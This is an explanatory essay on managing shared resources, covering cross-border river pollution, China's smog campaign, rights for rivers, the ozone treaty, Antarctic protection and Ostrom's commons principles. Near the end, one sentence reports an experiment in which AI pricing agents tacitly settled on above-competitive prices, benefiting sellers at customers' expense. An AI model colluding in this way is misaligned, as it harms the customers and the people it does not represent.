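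The sewage example shows why. If half the benefit of the works goes to people in the country downstream, each inhabitant at home gains only 10 dollars. The leader then prefers the works only if the winning coalition is the entire population of 10 million, and no democratic leader needs that many supporters. Greenhouse gases are the extreme case, because nearly all the benefit of a country's cuts goes to foreigners and people not yet born. Also, nobody can trace a drought to a particular car the way voters can trace the smoke they smell to a chimney.

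### Rivers and the people downstream

Researchers can test this directly in rivers, because rivers carry pollution in one direction and cross borders at known places. Most of the river studies measure biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria use as they break down waste. It is a good indicator of sewage.

In *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), the Rutgers economist Hilary Sigman compared rivers that cross national borders with rivers that stay in one country. Her results suggested that countries pollute international rivers substantially more than domestic ones, because a neighbour suffers the damage. But the estimates changed when she controlled for fixed differences between countries, so part of the gap may have come from which countries share rivers.

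Sigman (2002) then asked, in *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources*, whether countries that trade heavily treat each other's water better, as they might if each depends on the other. The average pollution reading at 73 monitoring stations on international rivers was 8.6 milligrams per litre, more than twice the level at which Americans consider a river unfit even for boating. Outside the European Union, her estimate implies that doubling the trade between two neighbours lowers pollution below the border by about a tenth. She found no such effect within the Union. Trade gives an upstream country only a small incentive to protect its neighbour's water.

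The same thing happens inside a single democracy. Many American states have taken over enforcement of the federal Clean Water Act. Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* estimates that water quality downstream of those states became 4 percent worse, at a cost of about $17 million a year.

Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, found a better way to isolate the effect of a border. Brazil often splits its counties, and their number rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. A split can put a border close to a monitoring station that used to be far from one. The river, the soil and the nearby town stay the same, but some of the people downstream now vote for a different mayor. Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 measurements from pairs of neighbouring stations in all eight of the country's major river basins.

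Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 percent for every kilometre closer a station was to the border where the river leaves the county. At the lower rate, ten kilometres add about 16 percent. After the border, pollution seems to fall by about 3 percent a kilometre as the river flows into the next county, where another mayor's voters live. Each additional border along a stretch of river raised pollution by about 3 percent.

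Lipscomb and Mobarak think counties push pollution downstream through their control of zoning. Satellite images of night lights show that riverside settlements grew more in the downstream parts of counties, and many such settlements lack sewers. Elections give mayors another reason to be lenient. Lipscomb and Mobarak cite a study of São Paulo state by Claudio Ferraz, who found that regulators granted more environmental licences in years when counties elected mayors.

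Counties do not split at random, and a growing town might both split and pollute more. Lipscomb and Mobarak allowed for this by comparing counties that had all split but whose borders had moved by different distances, and by checking that the pattern did not exist in the years before a split. Their estimates also show pollution rising more steeply as the river nears the border, as their theory predicts, although a finer test that treated the closest stations separately was too imprecise to confirm this. The study is the strongest evidence here that political rights protect only the people who hold them in the right place, because everyone along these rivers could vote, but the people harmed could not vote for the mayor who allowed the harm.

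The border effect was smaller where counties could negotiate more easily, and Brazil now encourages counties to form committees for each river basin. Treaties between countries can help in the same way. *Do Regional Environmental Agreements*, which also uses the United Nations water data, found that the more specific a water treaty is, the more it improves the rivers it covers.

A higher authority can change what local leaders want, even without elections. China's central government made cuts in certain pollutants a condition of promotion for local officials. In *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao found that those pollutants then fell at the borders, while pollutants the government had not listed did not.

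Elections can also make it harder for countries to agree. Spycher (2026), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, models two governments that negotiate an environmental treaty and then face voters. A green government has to moderate its demands to get the treaty ratified at home. A government that cares less about the environment can push more of the work onto the other country, so voters may gain by electing one. The result is theoretical, but it fits Bättig and Bernauer's finding that democracies promise more than they deliver.

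### China's air

China has no competitive national elections, yet it carried out one of the fastest air cleanups on record. In January 2013 smog covered Beijing for weeks. The American embassy had published readings from its rooftop monitor online since 2008, so residents knew that the air was far worse than officials admitted. In September 2013 the government set targets for 2017, and in 2014 the premier, Li Keqiang, declared "war" on pollution.

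Fine particles, known as PM2.5, are small enough to enter the bloodstream. In Beijing, their average concentration fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017, and to about 30 by 2024. Across China, average exposure fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017. Delhi, the capital of the world's largest democracy, still averages about 100 micrograms per cubic metre.

The embassy monitors show the same thing as the government's figures, which might be doubted because the government rewards officials for good ones. *Toward clean air in developing countries* uses the embassy data to estimate that the second phase of the campaign, which began in 2018, lowered PM2.5 in Beijing by nearly 19 micrograms per cubic meter, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 33. Local officials had cheated before. When the central government replaced their measurements with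 automatic monitors, reported levels of larger particles rose by 35 percent, according to a study by Michael Greenstone and colleagues.

The theory of the winning coalition allows for an exception like this. Party leaders live in Beijing and breathe its air, so they gained from the cleanup, and they had reason to fear the anger of the city's middle class. Citizens also had some influence without a vote. In a national experiment that Mark Buntaine and colleagues published in 2024, volunteers reported polluting firms to the regulator, some privately and others on social media. The public complaints reduced violations and emissions substantially, while the private ones had a much smaller effect.

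The government decided how much of a voice people had. In 2015 censors removed *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog by the journalist Chai Jing, after it had drawn well over 100 million views within days. Villagers in northern China had little say when officials banned coal stoves in 2017. In some places the ban came before gas heating was ready, and some homes and schools went without heat that winter. China emitted more carbon dioxide in 2023 than in 2013. Its leaders, like elected ones, dealt first with the pollution their own public could see.

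### Legal rights for rivers

Rivers and people not yet born cannot vote. In 1972 the law professor Christopher Stone proposed in *Should Trees Have Standing?* that a river could have a guardian who sues in its name, just as other people already exercise the legal rights of companies and small children. The court would count the damage to the river itself as well as the losses of people who use it, and any compensation would pay for restoring the river.

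Stone hurried the article into print because the US Supreme Court was considering whether the Sierra Club, a conservation group, could sue to stop a Disney ski resort in a California valley. The club lost by four votes to three because it had not claimed that its own members would be harmed. Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent. The delay and growing opposition still helped to end the project, and Congress added the valley to a national park in 1978.

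Rights of nature have since become a movement. In *Anti-Democratic Rights of Nature*, Noah Sachs, a law professor and critic of the movement, cites a count of 409 initiatives worldwide, including laws and court decisions. But he notes that much of the legislation goes unenforced and that rights-of-nature claims have mostly lost in American courts. In 2019, voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm sued the next day, and a year later a federal judge struck the measure down as too vague.

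Ecuador provides the best evidence that legal rights for nature can change an outcome. It wrote them into its constitution in 2008, and in 2021 its Constitutional Court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest where the state mining company held concessions. The court could overrule the government because the rights were constitutional and the judges were willing to enforce them.

Sachs objects that a forest cannot say what it wants, so judges and activists would decide in its name and could overturn laws that most voters support. He also expects people to use rights of nature to sue one another for purposes that have little to do with nature. The objection is weaker against a law that covers one river and names its guardians than against one that gives rights to every living thing, the long-term aim he mainly attacks.

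In *You Can't Negotiate with a Beetle* (2010), the law professor Mary Christina Wood argues that American agencies have used their discretion to permit environmental damage because private interests usually win. She would make officials trustees of air, water and wildlife, with a duty, enforceable in court, to preserve them for later generations.

Courts have occasionally given future people some protection. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030 and so threatened the freedom of the young people who had sued. Within months parliament raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55 to 65 percent. However, the plaintiffs were alive and could hire lawyers, so the case helps future people only as far as their interests match those of today's young people.

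### The Whanganui River

In March 2017, New Zealand's parliament passed a settlement with the Māori tribes who live along the Whanganui, the country's longest navigable river. The tribes had been claiming the river in court and in petitions for more than a century. The act recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person. Two guardians speak for it, one nominated by the tribes and the other by the government. The government also paid 80 million New Zealand dollars in compensation and put 30 million into a fund for the river's health.

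The guardians have a say in planning decisions but cannot veto a project, and officials must take the river's status into account. In an early test, work on a cycle bridge near the city of Whanganui stopped while the authorities consulted local Māori they had left out of the planning.

The law left existing uses alone. Since the 1970s a hydroelectric scheme has diverted much of the water from the Whanganui's headwaters into another river system, and the power company's permits run until 2039. The settlement has clearly changed whom officials must listen to, but there is much less evidence that it has changed the water, which still carries heavy loads of silt from eroding farmland. The settlement also depended heavily on the tribes, who could speak for themselves and fought for the river for generations. A river without such people would be unlikely to get a similar settlement.

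### Guardians for future generations

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what these bodies do and make recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, but they may decline to follow a recommendation if they explain why.

The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the government over a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds and crossed protected wetlands. The government's lawyer told the public inquiry that she had misread the law, and the inspector recommended building the road. In June 2019 the new First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it. He cited the cost and said he would have refused on environmental grounds anyway. Howe had helped make the case against the road, but Drakeford was already known to be sceptical,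 so her influence is hard to separate from his own views.

The courts have not given the Welsh law much force. In 2019 parents used it to challenge the closure of a school, and a High Court judge refused to hear the claim, calling the law's duties "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

Israel and Hungary gave their guardians for future generations more power, but both countries later lost those guardians. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 with the right to see bills early and ask for time to study them. Members of parliament came to resent the delays. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor, and they later abolished the post.

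Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. He could investigate complaints, demand documents, join court cases and, in some circumstances, have an official decision suspended. In one of his best-known cases, he opposed a government-backed plan for a straw-burning power station at Szerencs, beside the Tokaj vineyards, a World Heritage Site. The station was never built, though local winemakers had been fighting it too.

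Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. It merged the specialised ombudsmen into a single office, where a deputy with fewer powers was responsible for future generations. Fülöp resigned later that year. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a guardian who can delay a government seems to need protection from that government's majority.

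The new constitution kept one protection, which obliges the state and everyone else to preserve water, farmland and forests for future generations. In 2018 parliament passed a bill to let people drill wells without a permit. President János Áder sent it to the Constitutional Court, which struck it down, partly because of that clause.

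## Who spoke for the ozone layer and Antarctica when rivals agreed to protect them?

The ozone layer and Antarctica lie largely beyond any one government's control, so no country could have appointed a guardian with real authority over either. Yet rival governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in a 1987 treaty and Antarctica in a 1991 treaty. Scientists and campaigners had spent years pressing for these protections, and the key governments also had their own reasons to agree.

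### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it, mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers adopted for refrigerators because the older coolants were poisonous or could catch fire. By the 1970s their biggest use was in spray cans.

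In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what happens to CFCs after their release. CFCs are so stable that they drift up through the lower air intact, until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, then passes that atom to another loose oxygen atom and is free to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

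Molina and Rowland also called publicly for an end to CFCs in spray cans. The law professor Cass Sunstein describes the political response in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". But American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans. The change cost little because other sprays worked nearly as well.

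Europe did not follow the American ban on CFC aerosols. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. European governments settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of emissions. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known earlier what they knew by then. After eight years of advocacy, one large country and a few small ones had adopted a cheap measure, and there was no international limit.

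The talks then became a contest over who would pay. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, a step that would have cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which suited its producers because they had spare capacity. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, kept the negotiations going. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

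Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1950s. The "hole" alarmed the public, but researchers did not establish that CFCs caused it until after governments signed the treaty. Negotiators acted on Molina and Rowland's theory and a large 1986 scientific review.

### Why the United States and DuPont changed sides

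The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs further. The suit led to a deadline, so American producers had to expect new limits at home whatever other countries did, and a treaty would at least bind their foreign competitors too.

In 1986 DuPont publicly backed an international limit on CFCs. Sunstein finds its motives unclear but lists several plausible ones: CFCs were not especially profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and it expected to do better than foreign firms at selling substitutes. DuPont itself warned that production would move to countries outside any agreement unless nearly everyone joined. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had already developed the new chemicals in secret. The campaigners therefore influenced DuPont mainly by changing what it could expect to earn.

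The Reagan administration was divided. Newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty, and environmentalists mocked him. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action. Then the president's Council of Economic Advisers unexpectedly concluded that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. The EPA estimated that controls would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars and, if every country complied, bring Americans benefits of about 3.6 trillion dollars, chiefly from deaths avoided. If the United States complied alone, the benefits would still be about 1.4 trillion dollars, or 65 times the cost.

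Sunstein concludes that the United States did not face the herdsman's problem, because the benefits of cutting CFCs exceeded the costs even if no other country cut them. That result depended on whom the government counted. Both the EPA and the Council projected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and most of those people had not been born. Officials used a fairly low discount rate. A loss of a million dollars 150 years away counts as about 51,000 dollars today at a rate of 2 percent, but as about 39 dollars at 7 percent. The government was therefore already including future Americans, who had no vote, in the national interest.

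Tolba worked to turn this interest into a text. He met the heads of the main delegations privately, pressed for deep cuts, and argued that poorer countries needed extra time and help. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, lobbied for the same cuts in other capitals. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Soviet Union, still the United States' military rival, signed later that year, after negotiators let it count factories it was already building under its five-year plan.

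### How joining came to pay

The American calculation did not apply to every country. Skin cancer is rarer among people with dark skin, and India and China wanted cheap refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) how the treaty gave such countries a reason to join. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with outsiders. Since 1990, rich members have also paid poorer members' costs of switching through a Multilateral Fund.

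Suppose, with invented numbers, that 101 equal countries trade refrigerators and other CFC goods, and each earns 0.2 a year from its trade with each of the others. Giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and brings it 2 in better health, so it would not give them up for the health benefit alone. Under the trade ban, members trade these goods only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If 70 of the other 100 countries have joined, a member earns 14 from trade and an outsider 6. The difference of 8 equals the net cost of joining. Once more than 70 are in, each remaining country gains by joining, even if it considers only its own interests. If the fund pays 6 of the 10, the turning point drops to 55.

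The first members therefore need other reasons to join, and for rich countries those reasons were the health benefits. The treaty also took effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of world CFC use had ratified it.

According to Barrett, the threat of a trade ban was believable because carrying it out would have helped the members. Without a ban, CFC factories would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. For the same reason, the treaty limits each country's consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, as well as its production. Barrett reports that members never had to use the ban to punish a country that stayed out. India had planned to expand its CFC industry but saw its potential market shrinking, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined in 1992, with the promise of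 payments.

Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without ratifying a new agreement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists this among the protocol's main innovations. By 1998 members had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times, and the planned halving had become a complete phase-out.

### Recovery and the Kigali Amendment

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The Antarctic hole still opens every spring, but the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone loss was about a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026).

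WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies stay in place. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Recovery may take longer than projected in some regions because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent would escape. A study in *Nature Communications* in April 2026 put the figure at about 3.6 percent and found that this use had grown by 163 percent since 2000. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's estimate that the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions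 by about seven years.

There has also been cheating. In 2018 atmospheric monitors showed that someone was making CFC-11 again, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a gas in the air, but nobody had an independent count of the catch at the height of Soviet whaling. Atmospheric monitoring still has gaps, and in November 2026 the members failed to agree on how to run new stations in the regions that lack them.

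Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. On 15 October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, members agreed to cut these too. Rich countries must reduce HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and poorer ones by 80 to 85 percent by 2045 or 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and projects that the cuts will avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

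Commercial motives helped again when American chemical companies, which had developed replacements for HFCs, lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved it in 2022 with votes from both parties. Funding for poorer countries has become harder to secure. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. Members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money.

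### Antarctica as a military bargain

The first agreement to protect Antarctica arose from territorial and military rivalry and had little to do with wildlife. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent by the 1940s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised no claims and reserved the right to make their own. During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, the Soviet Union built stations in the sector that Australia claimed, and Australia feared that military bases would follow.

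President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries with scientists in Antarctica to negotiate, and all twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It allows only peaceful activity, freezes the territorial claims without settling them, and bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Any government with a full say in running the treaty may inspect any station at any time. Moscow resisted inspectors on Soviet soil in the test ban talks but accepted them in Antarctica, presumably because it had nothing to hide there.

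Each state gained by keeping its rivals' forces out of Antarctica, and none gave up a base or weapon it valued. The scientists' programme gave the states a working example of cooperation. Antarctica's environment benefited incidentally, and the Antarctic Treaty mentions the conservation of living things only as a subject for later meetings.

### The mining convention that two governments refused

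The oil shocks of the 1970s made governments wonder what lay under Antarctica's ice. No one had found a deposit worth extracting, but the Antarctic Treaty had no rules on who could mine or on what terms. After six years of talks, its members adopted a minerals convention in Wellington in June 1988. It would have allowed mining only after an environmental review and only in areas that every member of a new commission had agreed to open. Supporters argued that strict rules were safer than none, while opponents expected the rules to encourage mining.

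Opponents of the convention had been organising for a decade. Campaign groups formed the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition in the late 1970s and demanded a "world park". Greenpeace set up a year-round base on Ross Island in 1987, from which its staff inspected government stations and publicised their rubbish dumps. The French film-maker Jacques Cousteau, famous for his underwater films, collected more than a million signatures against the convention and lobbied heads of government. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship ran aground and leaked fuel near an American station, and two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska.

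These campaigns needed to persuade only one government with a territorial claim, because the convention could take effect only if all such governments ratified it. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. His treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected that Australia would give up royalties from land it claimed. Hawke's party also needed environmentally minded voters at the next election, and the opposition had already come out against the convention. France joined Australia within months. Its prime minister, Michel Rocard, had to consider Cousteau's petition, and perhaps also France's standing in the Pacific after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985.

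Britain, Japan and the United States held out longer. The American government accepted a ban in July 1991, after negotiators made it easier to revisit, and the members signed the Madrid Protocol that October. It prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any member with a full say can call a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would then require binding rules for mining, and all 26 states that had a full say in 1991 would have to ratify the change. If a change wins approval but does not take effect within three years, a country may withdraw from the protocol.

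Campaigners had more influence on Antarctica than on ozone. They changed the policy of governments that had spent six years negotiating rules that would allow mining. But Australia had a material reason to object, oil was cheap after 1986, and no company had invested in a mine, so the governments gave up something none of them was yet using.

### Krill and the marine reserves

Ships already fish the seas around Antarctica for krill, small shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. The catch is used in fish feed and food supplements. A commission founded under a 1980 convention manages the fishery. Its 26 member states and the European Union decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

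In 2009 the commission committed to a system of marine reserves. It has created two, the second in the Ross Sea in 2016. China and Russia dropped their objections to that one after years of diplomacy, a reduction in its size, and a 35-year limit on its main protections. Four more proposals would bring the protected share of the Southern Ocean to 26 percent, according to Heath (2026) in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. China and Russia have blocked new reserves for a decade. In October 2026 China seemed to have its own reserve to propose, along with changes to the conservation rules like those Russia had sought, according to Walters (2026) in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*. The talks in Hobart ended on 30 October without new reserves or new krill rules, for the tenth year running, according to a campaign group cited by Heilprin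 (2026) in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*.

The krill limit shows how much depends on which rules stay in force when members cannot agree. In the main fishing area, ships may take up to 620,000 tonnes a year until members agree on how to divide a larger catch. A separate rule, which spread the catch so that ships would not concentrate where penguins and whales feed, expired after members failed to renew it in 2024. The fleet reached the limit for the first time in 2025 and again on 12 August 2026, which closed the fishery more than three months early, as Walters reports in *The krill crisis*.

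The need for consensus lets a single government refuse permission, which helped to stop mining but now allows fishing states to block reserves. The reserves have plenty of advocates, including the coalition that fought the minerals convention and most of the commission's members. More than 150 scientific studies support the reserve that Chile and Argentina propose off the Antarctic Peninsula. But unlike in 1991, some of the states with a veto now have something to lose, whether present catches, future ones or influence in the region. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these motivates them.

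### Which explanation carries most weight

Sunstein explains the protection of the ozone layer by self-interest, and the American figures strongly support this. Self-interest explains less about Europe, where governments resisted for a decade even though people there also get skin cancer. The estimates mattered once producers stopped opposing them. In a reply published with a later version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw doubts that cost–benefit analysis is a reliable guide and suggests that governments may act on other considerations.

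Economists also dispute whether the treaty did anything. Many countries cut CFCs before it took effect, and by more than it required, so it may only have formalized cuts they would have made anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* compares the emissions implied by the treaty with those implied by countries' earlier, separate policies, and concludes that the treaty made a real difference. That seems right at least for countries such as India, which changed its plans once the trade ban and the fund were in place.

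Cheap substitutes for CFCs resulted partly from the agreement. DuPont had little reason to finish developing them while CFCs remained legal and cheaper, and the treaty guaranteed that the substitutes would have a market. Governments that wait for cheap alternatives before regulating may therefore delay regulation for a long time.

Climate negotiations are a useful comparison because they have had plenty of both science and campaigners. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for rich countries only. Influential estimates at the time implied that the United States would lose by complying, even if every other country complied. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement, and President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001.

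Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and demand large cuts, all at once, and that Kyoto did none of these. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but it could hold out for a generous limit in that period or simply not take part. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, was about 25 percent above that level in 2005, and later withdrew. Montreal's trade ban would be hard to copy for greenhouse gases. Customs officers can identify a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but nearly every product takes energy to make, and two identical products may have caused very different emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

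Some of the missing conditions have since appeared. Solar panels and batteries have become cheap, and China, their largest producer, stands to profit from selling them, as DuPont did from selling new coolants. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. But oil and coal producers have far more to lose than CFC makers did, and few are well placed to sell the replacements.

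Both agreements needed someone to speak for the commons, but that was not enough to secure either one. The need was clearest for ozone, because nobody can see the ozone layer and no government could have known it had an interest in CFCs until chemists told it. Even then, American advocates got no treaty until their own government and the country's largest CFC producer expected to gain from one. In Antarctica, Cousteau and Greenpeace needed only governments that would lose little by agreeing, one or two of which could block the rest. The krill dispute suggests that even this weaker condition can lapse. Advocates are still active and the science is stronger, but they have not yet persuaded a state that wants to fish.

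## When do users govern a commons well, and would AI agents meet those conditions?

Any government in the Antarctic krill commission can block a new rule. Many farmers, herders and fishermen have managed their shared resources better, in some places for centuries. Elinor Ostrom compared such groups with others that had failed, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features the lasting ones shared. She called them design principles, although most of the groups had found them by trial and error.

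### The water court of Valencia

One of her main examples is the farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, where summers are dry and farmers irrigate with canals from the river Turia. In 1435, when the irrigation system was already centuries old, 84 of the farmers met to approve written rules for two of the canals.

The right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so there is little doubt about who may take it. The farmers along a canal take turns. In a normal year each may use as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none, and in a drought the crops in most danger come first. The farmers elect an official called a syndic, who must farm irrigated land himself, and they can change the rules of their canal. Patrolmen watch the gates, and so does the farmer waiting for the next turn. Most fines are small. On Thursdays the syndics sit outside the cathedral door, hear disputes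 without lawyers and decide on the spot, and the syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision. Spain's rulers have mostly left the court alone. Each canal manages its own affairs, but the syndics decide together when to apply the drought rules.

These arrangements satisfy all eight principles, but Ostrom derived them partly from Valencia, so other cases make a better test. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 77 cases drawn from 91 later studies. For each case, it records whether the users managed the resource well over the long term and which principles they followed. The review splits three of the principles in two, and the totals below differ because few cases had information on everything.

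| Principle | Successes where users met it | Successes where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what each user puts in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
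| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups organised within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every row supports Ostrom, though the last result could be due to chance. The figures are only correlations, and the cause may sometimes run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. Cox and colleagues also relied on each researcher's judgement of success.

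Several critics think the principles leave out the most important condition. Singleton and Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups could make and keep such rules because each was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". Others found that cooperation weakens when villagers can earn a living elsewhere, because a member who no longer needs the forest or the canal has less to lose by cheating. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete. They did not test whether it applies to large systems, such as an ocean shared by states, and are unsure whether it does.

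### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested some of these ideas on volunteers. The title is a reply to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the full series of experiments.

Eight players each received tokens in every round and divided them between two investments. One always paid 5 cents a token. The other was a common pool that paid less per token the more the group put in. The group earned the most when it put in 36 tokens, at which point the pool paid 14 cents a token. But if each player thought only of his own earnings, the group would put in 64 tokens, and the return would fall to 7 cents. At 72 tokens the pool paid no more than the safe investment, like the open fishery whose profit newcomers had competed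 away.

Groups with 10 tokens per player and no chance to talk captured 37 percent of the possible gain, close to the 39 percent that self-interest would predict. When players could meet face to face before each round, they captured nearly all of it, although nobody could enforce their promises. They broke those promises in only 19 of 368 decisions. The temptation was greater with 25 tokens each:

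| Rules, with 25 tokens per player | Share of the possible gain | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | |
| Fines without talk | 39%, before the cost of fining | |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| One talk, then fines | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | |
| Groups that wrote their own rules and fines | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that could have done so but did not | 56% | 42% |

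Players had to pay a fee to fine someone, and they did it far more often than economic theory predicts. When players could not talk to each other, the cost of fining cancelled the benefit. Some players who had been fined took revenge on those who had invested least, assuming they had imposed the fines. Talking worked partly by shaming cheats. A remark like "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to bring a cheat back into line.

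Only six groups had the chance to write their own rules, and the four that did may already have been more cooperative. The evidence that talk helps is stronger. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, a later experiment with a more realistic payoff than most studies of punishment, found that talk and informal agreements raised cooperation, while fines did not, with or without talk.

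### What the members owe to everyone else

Boundaries work by keeping people out. Cox and colleagues quote a study of village fisheries that describes excluding outsiders as the villagers' main way of controlling how much fishing took place. In Maine, lobstermen have long defended their harbour's waters by cutting the lines of strangers' traps. This has probably been good for the lobsters, but it has harmed the fishers who were kept out.

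A well-run group can also agree on something that harms people who never wanted to join. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI programs setting prices for competing sellers settled on prices above the competitive level. This restraint benefited the sellers at their customers' expense.

The 2010 review assessed only whether a community had looked after its own resource, so it would not record such harm. A village that let its lagoon recover by fishing off the next village's coast could count as a success. The principle on changing the rules does refer to the people whom the rules affect, which could include the next village. But in practice Ostrom's groups meant the users, and the first principle had already defined who they were. Outsiders have a better chance under the last principle, if the larger body above the group also answers to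 them. For example, Brazilian counties form committees for a whole river basin, and people downstream have representatives on them too.

### Language models with a lake to share

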